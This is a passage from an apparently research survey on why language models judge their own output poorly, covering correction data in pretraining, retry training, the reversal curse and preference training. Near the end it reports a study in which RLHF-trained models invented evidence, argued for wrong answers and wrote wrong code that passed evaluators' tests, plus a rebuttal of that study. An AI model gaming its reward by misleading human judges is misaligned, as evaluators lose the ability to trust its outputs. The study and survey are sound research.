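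With that addition, the exposure bias explanation is close to the explanation that training data lacks examples of correction, but the two suggest different remedies. If models miss their errors because they never see their own mistakes in training, they should need to train on those mistakes, as with DAgger. Yet Tsui used ordinary fine-tuning with teacher forcing on the 5,306 examples, which contained other models' corrections. This removed most of the blind spot, at least for errors that somebody else had inserted. Nobody has shown that it works as well on a model's own errors.

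The conversational role of the text (user or model) has an effect of its own. Tsui measured the average difference in two small models' internal activations between errors in the user's message and errors in the model's own reply, then shifted the activations in the second case towards the first. On school mathematics, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. But the model reached 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so the shift recovered only part of the difference. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way. The role seems to affect whether a model uses its ability to correct errors, and the fine-tuning data is the most likely reason.

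A lack of correction examples is therefore the best-supported cause of the blind spot, though the evidence comes largely from one researcher's experiments. It explains much less of the evaluation deficit. Jiang and colleagues asked models to choose among their own answers, which were included in a new request. That condition favours correction in Tsui's test, but choosing still added almost nothing. Even in that condition, Tsui's small models left most of their own real errors uncorrected. Fine-tuning data without corrections can explain why a model doesn't apply its judgement to its own reply, but not why that judgement is poor when someone asks for it. A shortage of corrections in pretraining data could still be part of the reason.

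## Is there too little text in which mistakes are found and explained?

Most published text is finished work, so readers don't see the mistakes its authors removed or how they found them. Teachers' marks and editors' comments mostly stay private. Developers also filter the text they collect for quality, which may remove some of the faulty writing that did get published. If this leaves too few examples of people finding and explaining mistakes, models have much less material for learning to judge writing than for learning to produce it.

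Text in which authors correct themselves as they go would teach a model to recover from its own errors, while criticism of finished work would teach it to judge text it is given. Most experiments so far concern self-correction, so they test only part of the hypothesis.

### What web text contains

The obvious sources of judgement are code reviews, question-and-answer sites, peer reviews, marked exercises and the discussion pages of wikis. There seems to be no published measurement of how much of a pretraining corpus they make up. The closest figures come from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, who sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 formats, using a small classifier trained to imitate a large model's labels. Three of the formats are likely to contain some judgement. The researchers also measured how two popular quality filters change each format's share:

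| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Total | 11.0% | 5.8% | 16.2% |

These shares don't measure how much of the text is criticism. Many comments just agree or change the subject, and a typical user review judges something the model can't inspect, such as a restaurant. Each page gets only one label, for its most prominent format, so a few comments under a long article may not be counted. Code reviews, peer reviews, marked exercises and wiki discussions have no category of their own.

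The table only partly supports the claim about quality filters. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages a model rates as educational, roughly halves the total. DCLM-fasttext, which keeps pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations, raises it by about half. But a filter can keep more forum pages and still discard the ones with mistakes, and Wettig and colleagues' categories don't capture factual errors.

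Developers have a reason to prefer correct text. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) rated web documents on several scales and found that training on those with the highest technical correctness generally improved results on reasoning, mathematics and coding benchmarks. It measured those results by the loss on benchmark answers, so a developer who tuned a filter this way might not notice if the filter made the model worse at evaluation.

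Cruder filters, based on surface features such as word length and repetition, can also remove technical text, in which later passages often depend on earlier ones being right. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied a standard set of such rules to web pages about science, code and mathematics that its developers had selected by other means. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each group. The report gives no figure for how much of this text contained criticism.

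Even a small share of a large corpus is a lot of text. Suppose that 1% of the text in the three formats above criticised something specific (an invented figure). A corpus of ten trillion tokens with the unfiltered proportions would then contain 11 billion tokens of criticism, more than anyone could read. Any shortage must be in criticism's share of the text, or in how often it appears next to the work being criticised.

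Some marked work is available for training. *CSRP* (2026), a system for correcting Chinese text, continued a model's pretraining on 5.9 million samples, 1.2 million of which came from collections of corrected writing by learners. Judgments on public forums are less dependable. *WorldPM* (2025), which trained models to predict people's preferences between forum answers, tried discarding the preferences that an existing reward model disagreed with. When the training data came from Quora, this improved results on every benchmark. It made less difference with data from Stack Exchange, which has stricter quality control.

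### Pretraining on mistakes

In Part 2.2 of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether mistakes in pretraining text help. They used a program to write school-style word problems, about things like the number of backpacks in a film studio, and their solutions. The arithmetic is easy because all numbers stay below 23. The order of the steps is the difficult part, because the model can calculate each quantity only after the ones it depends on. The most common mistake is starting on a quantity too early.

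To create training text with mistakes, the program sometimes began a step by naming a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, added a marker meaning "go back", and then continued correctly. Ye and colleagues call this retry data. They pretrained models from scratch on either retry data or error-free solutions, using the same number of tokens for both. In one set, the training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, the model trained on error-free solutions got 78% right, and the best models trained on retry data got about 94%. The best results came from the highest error rate tested, at which the program inserted a mistake at half of the steps.

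The models learned this without learning to make the mistakes. When the program inserted errors at a fifth of the steps, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. These corrections are enough to explain the gain at this error rate, but the models may also have made better first choices. A wrong quantity followed by the marker is in effect a labelled error, which the detectors in Karbasi and colleagues' theorems lacked.

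Models trained only on correct solutions also represented some of their mistakes internally. Ye and colleagues trained a small probe to predict, from a model's activations just after it named a quantity, whether that quantity was ready to be computed. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but it flagged only about 60% of the model's first mistakes. As with Is-It-Valid, most possible errors are easy to reject, but the ones the model makes are harder. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) traced many of these mistakes to internal states that wrongly marked a quantity as ready, in some cases before the model had written anything.

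Ye and colleagues conclude that detecting errors is easy and correcting them is a separate, harder skill. But when they used the probe to decide when the model should retry a step, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. It rose much more with a detector that was always right, even though the model was no better at finding alternatives. Much of the remaining difficulty must therefore have been in detecting the model's own mistakes.

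They also tried teaching correction after pretraining. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a limited set of additions to them. The table gives average accuracy over all the tests, using retry data with errors at a fifth of the steps:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8% |
| Error-free pretraining, then LoRA on retry data | 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on settings |
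| Error-free pretraining, then full training on retry data | 96.9% |
| Pretraining on retry data | 96.2% |

The third row shows that a model can learn to correct mistakes after pretraining, but this required what amounts to a second pretraining, with every parameter updated on as many tokens as in the first. Ye and colleagues recommend including mistakes and corrections in pretraining from the start.

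*Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) found the same pattern in models that predict the amino-acid sequences of peptides. Pretraining with errors and corrections improved accuracy for all nine species tested. Fine-tuning gave negligible gains, and the fine-tuned models never used the correction marker.

The mistakes in Ye and colleagues' data didn't have to be real to help. Naming a quantity from a later step, whether or not it could already be computed, raised average accuracy to 95.5% when done at a tenth of the steps, but lowered it to 74.6% when done at half of them. These models apparently learned not to skip ahead, which is useful but much narrower than judging a solution. The inserted corrections don't explain what was wrong, and the tests measure how well the models solve problems, not how well they judge other solutions.

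### Checking and backtracking in real models

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied ordinary models trained on web text. They first gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by writing (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

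Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviours that appear in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of these behaviours than the small Llama, but still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned the models before reinforcement learning on 1,000 Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed chosen behaviours. When the examples included backtracking, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. When they were instead padded to the same length with meaningless tokens, it reached only about 30 to 35%. Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the same behaviours.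 Llama could evidently check its work already, which in Countdown often means comparing a result with the target, but it rarely did so unprompted.

Gandhi and colleagues then looked for the habits in 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text. They report that checking and backtracking were infrequent even there. This is the most direct evidence of scarcity, though it relies on counts made by another model and concerns how solutions are written rather than reviews of them.

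They also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens made from documents that contained the behaviours, and trained a control model on the same amount of text made from documents that mostly didn't. A larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, and was instructed to include the behaviours in the first set. Reinforcement learning then brought the first Llama model to about Qwen's level, while the control improved little. The experiment therefore shows that text containing the behaviours helps, but not that selecting more of what people wrote would be enough. It also doesn't explain why Qwen already had the behaviours.

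Other researchers have tried to restore the missing reasoning on a larger scale. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web text as the compressed result of a thought process. It trains a model to infer the thoughts and learn from them along with the text. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) prompts a model to imitate an expert preparing to write a passage, and suggests phrases like "Wait, what was that formula again?" *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) inserts background knowledge and derivations between the two halves of a document.

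All three methods work backwards from existing text. Each is prompted or meant to explain how an author reached the finished passage, so they may add a lot of reasoning but few real mistakes. When that reasoning imitates hesitation before a correct formula, a model trained on it learns the style of self-checking but has no error to find.

### Why a little fine-tuning sometimes works

LoRA failed in Ye and colleagues' experiment, yet 1,000 examples were enough to prepare Llama for reinforcement learning, and Tsui's 5,306 examples removed most of a model's blind spot. The most likely reason is that the models' earlier training text differed. Ye and colleagues' models had been trained on text without mistakes, corrections or the marker for going back. Llama's training text presumably included many corrections, even if they made up a small share of it, so fine-tuning could make an existing behaviour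 more common instead of creating it.

Two studies of pretrained models suggest that ordinary text teaches some self-correction, even if examples of it are rare. According to *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pretrained model spontaneously reflected on its own work in only about 0.6% of cases on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but its internal activations already distinguished reflective from non-reflective states. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model, were given reasoning that contained deliberate errors. They corrected some of the errors, and versions with more pretraining pointed them out more often.

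The successful experiments also tested easier abilities. Tsui's main test used errors that the model hadn't made, and Countdown answers are simple to check. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models that had learned to catch inserted errors could catch natural ones. The researchers fine-tuned three models on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the worked solutions contained errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Accuracy barely improved on multiplication, and two of the models gained roughly 10 points on Sudoku.

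The fine-tuned Qwen model flagged 94% of inserted errors in Sudoku, but only 8% of the errors made by a version of itself that had trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, it flagged 78% of such errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it. The inserted errors resembled natural ones but occurred in different places. For multiplication, 10,000 random insertions reproduced more than 95% of the natural errors digit for digit.

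A model can spot an inserted error by comparing it with the step it would have written itself. This comparison fails when the model is inclined to make the same error, because the wrong step then looks right. This would explain why training on realistic errors inserted in random places does so little to help models find natural ones, though Wu and colleagues don't test the mechanism directly.

Training on corrections can also improve a model's answers without improving its judgement. *First Try Matters* (2025) fine-tuned two models on another model's solutions to 6,000 mathematics problems, varying the share of solutions that corrected a wrong answer rather than confirming a right one. A larger share of corrections brought no extra benefit. In a related experiment, training on more reflection mainly made the first answer more accurate and had little effect on correcting wrong ones.

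### A missing skill or an unused one?

The scarcity of such text explains fairly well why models rarely check their work. Checking is rare both in the mathematical text that Gandhi and colleagues examined and in pretrained models, and training on a small amount of text that shows it makes it common. But the same results are evidence against the idea that scarcity leaves models unable to check. If 1,000 examples with wrong answers are enough to make checking common, the model must already have been able to do it.

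Models' failure to recognize their own errors is a different problem, and more examples of the usual kind have done little to fix it. Ye and colleagues' results don't show whether including far more of these examples from the start of pretraining would help real models. A direct test would pretrain two models on the same text, one with added critiques, and compare how well they judge unfamiliar work. No such experiment on general web text seems to have been published. Even a corpus full of criticism would mostly show mistakes made by people or earlier models, because the errors a new model tends to make can only be collected once it has begun to write.

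## What does the reversal curse say about judging?

The order in which training text presents a fact also affects what a model can do with it. Suppose every text about Valentina Tereshkova's flight puts her name first, as in "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". A model trained on these texts can say who Tereshkova was, but it often can't answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*, where a model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when a question starts from B.

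If a model can use a fact only in the order it learned to write it, it may lack that knowledge when judging a text that states the fact in the opposite order.

### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people. For 30 facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training text also gave some other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The largest GPT-3 then answered questions in new wordings:

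| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because the test required an exact match, which is harder for a description than for a name. In the reverse direction, when given the description from a name-first fact, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. Neither larger models nor more data helped.

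To test for the same effect with facts about real people, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. Given those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son.

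The two percentages cover different sets of pairs, because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction. On those pairs, GPT-4 scored 100% in the first direction and 33% in reverse, though the 100% follows from how the researchers chose the pairs. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower its score in the reverse direction. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such training and weren't used to choose the pairs, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

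When the statement was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it correctly 97 to 100% of the time. The curse therefore concerns facts stored in a model's parameters, not its logical ability. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled experiments, in which training on both orders largely removed the failures.

Current models were trained on text that states many facts in both orders, which hides much of the problem. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that even trillions of tokens don't remove it, because so many facts are rare. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the original text leading up to each fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95 to 98% of them,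 so they had stored nearly all of the facts. The models still did worse on questions whose answer was the item Wikipedia mentioned first. That disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice questions.

### Why the order matters

If we ignore the word "is", the loss on the sentence "A is B" is

$$L = -\ln p(A) - \ln p(B \mid A)$$

Training on text where A comes before B makes B more probable after A. It also makes A more probable given the text before it, but that text doesn't include B, so the loss has no term for $p(A \mid B)$. A perfect model of text would get that probability right anyway, but the training step doesn't make a real model do so. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the step adds information about B to the model's representation of A, but not the reverse.

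Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that the loss favours neither direction, since a corpus and its reversal pose the same training problem. This is true of a perfect model, which has the same loss whichever end it starts from. But the proof reverses the reading direction along with the text, so it doesn't show that a limited model reading from left to right would learn both orders equally easily, and the factoring example suggests that it wouldn't. The symmetry is also consistent with the curse, since a model trained only on reversed sentences would predict A from B but fail to predict B from A.

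The reversal curse therefore depends on which predictions a model is trained to make. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, got about 80% of reversed questions right, while Llama got none right. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.

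Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that the benefit of this training depends on making the model predict A from B. They tested two training methods that blank out words. BERT, an older model, filled in each blank using the words on both sides. Gemma, an ordinary next-token model, read a copy of the sentence with a blank in it and then predicted the full sentence. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. When the researchers never blanked out A, both scores fell to zero.

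Even when the models succeeded, they didn't seem to store a fact as a single record that they could use in both directions. Their internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't distinguish the step between the two from the step to certain other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the models store the two directions separately, but note that a linear classifier could miss a more complicated link.

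Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, at first seem to disagree. Masked diffusion models write by filling in blanks in any order, and they suffer less from the curse. Blanking out A in "A is B" teaches such a model to recover A from a B on its right. A reversed question puts B on the left, so this training doesn't obviously help. In a one-layer model, B contributes to the score for A by

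$$\alpha\, Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B supports A regardless of position, and $\alpha$ is how much attention the blank pays to B. Training on one word order increases $Y_{A,B}$, which helps with the other order too, as long as some attention still reaches B. Jeon and colleagues found signs of this mechanism in two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream.

This sharing is between two word orders, not between the two directions of recall. The theory has one weight, $Y_{A,B}$, for recalling A from B and another, $Y_{B,A}$, for recalling B from A, so it is compatible with separate entries.

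### A remedy without reversed facts

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", without including the reversed facts. They added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then correctly answered about half of the reversed questions, such as who Bob's wife is, compared with almost none when trained on the facts alone.

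A simplified table of weights for one couple shows how this could work. The columns are the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows are the outputs Alice and Bob:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower-left entry is the fact that leads from Alice to Bob, the diagonal entries come from the added sentences, and $x$ is the missing link from Bob to Alice. Under the paper's assumptions, training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the rows repeat a simple pattern. For $x \le 1$ the norm is $\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$, which is smallest at $x = 1$, so training fills in the missing link. Without the added sentences, the diagonal is free as well, and the norm is smallest when every entry except the original fact is zero. (The full proof also represents the relations "husband" and "wife".)

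Alice's name is a prediction target in the added sentences, as Coda-Forno and colleagues would require, but the model never has to predict it from Bob's. It may still get training on that step if it infers internally that Alice's husband is Bob. But adding these sentences doesn't work reliably. The success rate fell to about 10% for names three tokens long, and the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all. The model also tended to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

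### One fact asked four ways

A verdict usually concerns a statement that names both A and B. Suppose a model has read only that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, always with her name first:

| Question | Task | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| What did Daphne Barrington direct? | Forward recall | Recall the film from her name |
| Who directed *A Journey Through Time*? | Reverse recall | Fail, or try out names |
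| Did Daphne Barrington direct *A Journey Through Time*? | Accept a true statement | Recall the film from her name and find that it matches |
| Did Daphne Barrington direct *Abyssal Melodies*? | Reject a false statement | Recall the film from her name and find that it differs |

The curse affects only the question that asks for the director. Both yes-or-no questions supply the name, so the model can use the association it has learned. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

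$$\frac{p(B \mid A)}{p(B)} = \frac{p(A \mid B)}{p(A)}$$

The left-hand side measures how much more probable the film becomes when the name comes before it. If the film has a probability of 0.9 after Barrington's name and 0.001 after a typical director's, her name makes it 900 times as probable. This ratio is strong evidence for the statement, and computing it doesn't require the model to predict her name from the film.

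The model could answer the reverse question this way too, by going through names and checking which one makes it recall the film. This takes four recalls if the question offers four names, but without a list the model would have to search through everyone in its training data. Reasoning models may do some of this searching, which would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking before answering helped most with reversed questions and rare facts.

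A false statement is harder to reject when the name is wrong. For example, a model asked whether Uriah Hawthorne directed *A Journey Through Time* may recall that he composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but he could have done both. To rule him out, the model would need to recall that Barrington directed the film, which it can't do starting from the film's title. It can still answer "no" because it has no memory linking Hawthorne to the film, but then it will also reject true statements it has never read.

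### Starting from the wrong end

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, tested whether models use the association they have. They fine-tuned six small open models on similar facts about invented people, then asked them to produce the missing half of each fact or pick it from four options. The ranges cover all six models, and guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions:

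| Question | Learned name first | Learned description first |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the description from the name | 92–97% | 5–11% |
| Produce the name from the description | 0–4% | 85–94% |
| Pick the description, given the name | 65–75% | 24–28% |
| Pick the name, given the description | 65–78% | 22–31% |

The results for name-first facts support the argument above. Models that could almost never produce the name from the description could often pick it from a list.

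When the models learned a fact with the description before the name, they could produce the right name but did no better than chance when asked to pick it from a list. This seems to be because they start recalling from names even when they learned the fact from the description. When told to write down the relevant fact before choosing, they usually began with a name. One model, asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, wrote that Xavier Pendleton did and chose him, though the correct answer, Hawthorne, was among the options. Longer training didn't help, and practice questions improved the answers only for the people they covered.

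So naming both A and B lets a model use what it knows, but the model may not start from the one that came first in training. Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that this is a smaller problem for frontier models and facts from Wikipedia. Many of those facts probably appear elsewhere in other orders.

The name-first column also has a shortfall that order can't explain. LLaMA2-7B scored 92.3% when it produced descriptions from names but only 65.3% when it picked them from a list, although both tasks go from name to description, the order it had learned. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it recognised only about 54% of the descriptions. The comparison is rough because the production score includes credit for overlapping words, but a person who could recite a description would nearly always recognise it.

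### Judging that needs the reverse direction

The curse can't explain most of the evidence that models judge badly. West and colleagues asked questions about GPT-4's own stories, but the stories were in the prompt, and models can reverse facts that are in the prompt. In the study by Oh and colleagues, models misjudged answers to quiz questions that they had themselves answered correctly, so they had the knowledge in the direction they needed. And *The Future of Facts* reports that models trained only on plain statements could also accept and reject them. The curse is better evidence for the more general claim that next-token training can leave a model unable to use a fact in ways it wasn't trained to use it.

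Some judging requires the reverse direction. A judge that checks whether a discovery is credited to the right person may have to recall the discoverer from the discovery. A judge of an evasive reply may need to identify the question that the reply would properly answer. Most text puts questions before answers, so models get less practice at inferring questions from answers. In another of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, Llama-1 models were trained on instructions for answering particular questions. They followed over 80% of the instructions that gave the question first but under 7% of those that gave the answer first. That test relied on memorised pairs, whereas a judge given both the question and the reply can check whether the reply fits the question.

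Finding the cause of a fault can also mean working backwards from its symptoms. Medical textbooks often name a disease and then list its symptoms, while a diagnosis starts from the symptoms. But a forum post about a software bug typically opens with the error message and reaches the cause later, so a model trained on many such posts has had practice going from symptom to cause. How hard a fault is for a model to trace should therefore depend partly on the order in which people usually describe its symptoms and cause. Once someone suggests a cause, the model can work forwards by predicting what that cause would produce and comparing the prediction with what happened.

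## What do preference training and reinforcement learning teach about judging?

Preference training and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards both depend on judging replies, but the model that writes the replies doesn't necessarily learn to judge them.

### A judge in a separate network

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics of preference training. The usual procedure assumes that each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the scores determine how often people prefer one reply to another. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives the probability that they prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$:

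$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

When two replies have equal scores, each wins half the time. A reply that scores one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and a reply that scores two points higher wins 88%.

The developer then trains a reward model to estimate the scores. It is often a copy of the language model after supervised fine-tuning, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. If $y_w$ is the reply that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the loss is

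$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new replies and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fine-tuned model from which training began. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards replies unlike any that the reward model learned to score, or write the same high-scoring reply every time.

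In this procedure, the reward model learns to judge responses. The policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, but its objective doesn't include predicting scores or preferences. Developers usually release only the policy, so people who ask a chatbot to judge something are not using the network that learned from the comparisons.

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so adding 100 points to the score of every reply to that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. From comparisons alone, the model can learn that one proof is better than another without learning whether either is correct.

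### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the policy contains a judge after all. For any reward, an exact formula gives the policy that maximises the objective:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

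$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two replies. The term before it, called the implicit reward, measures how much more probable training has made a reply. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any set of scores that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts the implicit reward into the reward model's loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

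Suppose a model is eight times as likely to write the rejected reply as the preferred one, and training reduces this to twice as likely. The preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one has risen fourfold, so the preferred reply has the higher implicit reward. But the model is still more likely to write the rejected reply.

This difference matters for interpreting a study that seems to contradict Rafailov and colleagues. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often models give the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. Four open preference-trained models did so on only 40 to 42% of the pairs in one dataset. People tend to prefer longer replies, which have lower total probabilities, but adjusting for length raised the figures to only 53 or 54%, little better than chance. The researchers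 calculated that perfect training on such comparisons would typically have reached more than 90%.

They explain part of the gap with a simple result. If the rejected reply starts out more probable by $c$ nats, DPO reverses the order only once the loss on that pair falls to

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta c}\right)$$

The loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the difference is 50 nats, which is easily possible for replies of a few hundred tokens, the loss must fall to 0.0067 before a wrongly ordered pair changes order. When the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs had changed order by the time the loss on unseen comparisons was lowest.

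But Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested raw probabilities because those determine what a model writes, and they note that the implicit reward can rank replies differently. During the same training, the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected replies generally grew. So the model did learn about the comparisons, but much of what it learned did not show in its raw probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues found something similar when they corrected probabilities for how common each phrasing is.

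In the same study, fine-tuning models only on the preferred replies barely improved their rankings of replies, as expected, since this training never shows them a rejected reply. Late in DPO training, the rankings kept improving while GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the model's own replies less often, so getting better at ranking other text does not guarantee better writing.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the implicit judge performs poorly on text that differs from its training data, where separate reward models do better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) points out that the judge's quality depends on how well the language model generates text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) looks for the cause of this weakness in how the two kinds of judge compute their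 scores. Researchers still use implicit rewards, for example to improve a model further in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) and to choose training data in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025).

The implicit reward is also unavailable in ordinary use, because computing it requires the model's probabilities from both before and after preference training. The DPO loss also doesn't train a chatbot to state verdicts that match the implicit reward. This may be why the chat models that Jiang and colleagues tested gained no more from choosing among their own answers than base models did.

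### When approval outruns correctness

Whether the judge is a separate model or implicit in the policy, preference training teaches it what people approve of, and people approve of some wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model trains against such a judge. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a separate reward model.)

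One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. A seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a reward model trained on verdicts on such arguments or a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. In the other task, a coding model of similar size wrote programs for APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. Its reward depended only on the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

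The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. 35 evaluators had three minutes for each question about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
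| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than random guessing between the two answers. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

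Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments and ran it again, they found no support for the original claims. They do agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong outputs, so the study still shows that training against a flawed reward can produce text that fools people, but it is now weak evidence that ordinary preference training does so.

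Wen and colleagues tested human judges, so their study doesn't show whether the models could recognise their own misleading answers. A policy can learn to produce false arguments that earn a high reward without being able to detect that they are false. If preference training makes errors more convincing without teaching the policy to find them, it could widen the gap between writing and judging even if the policy judges no worse than before.

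### Right-or-wrong grading

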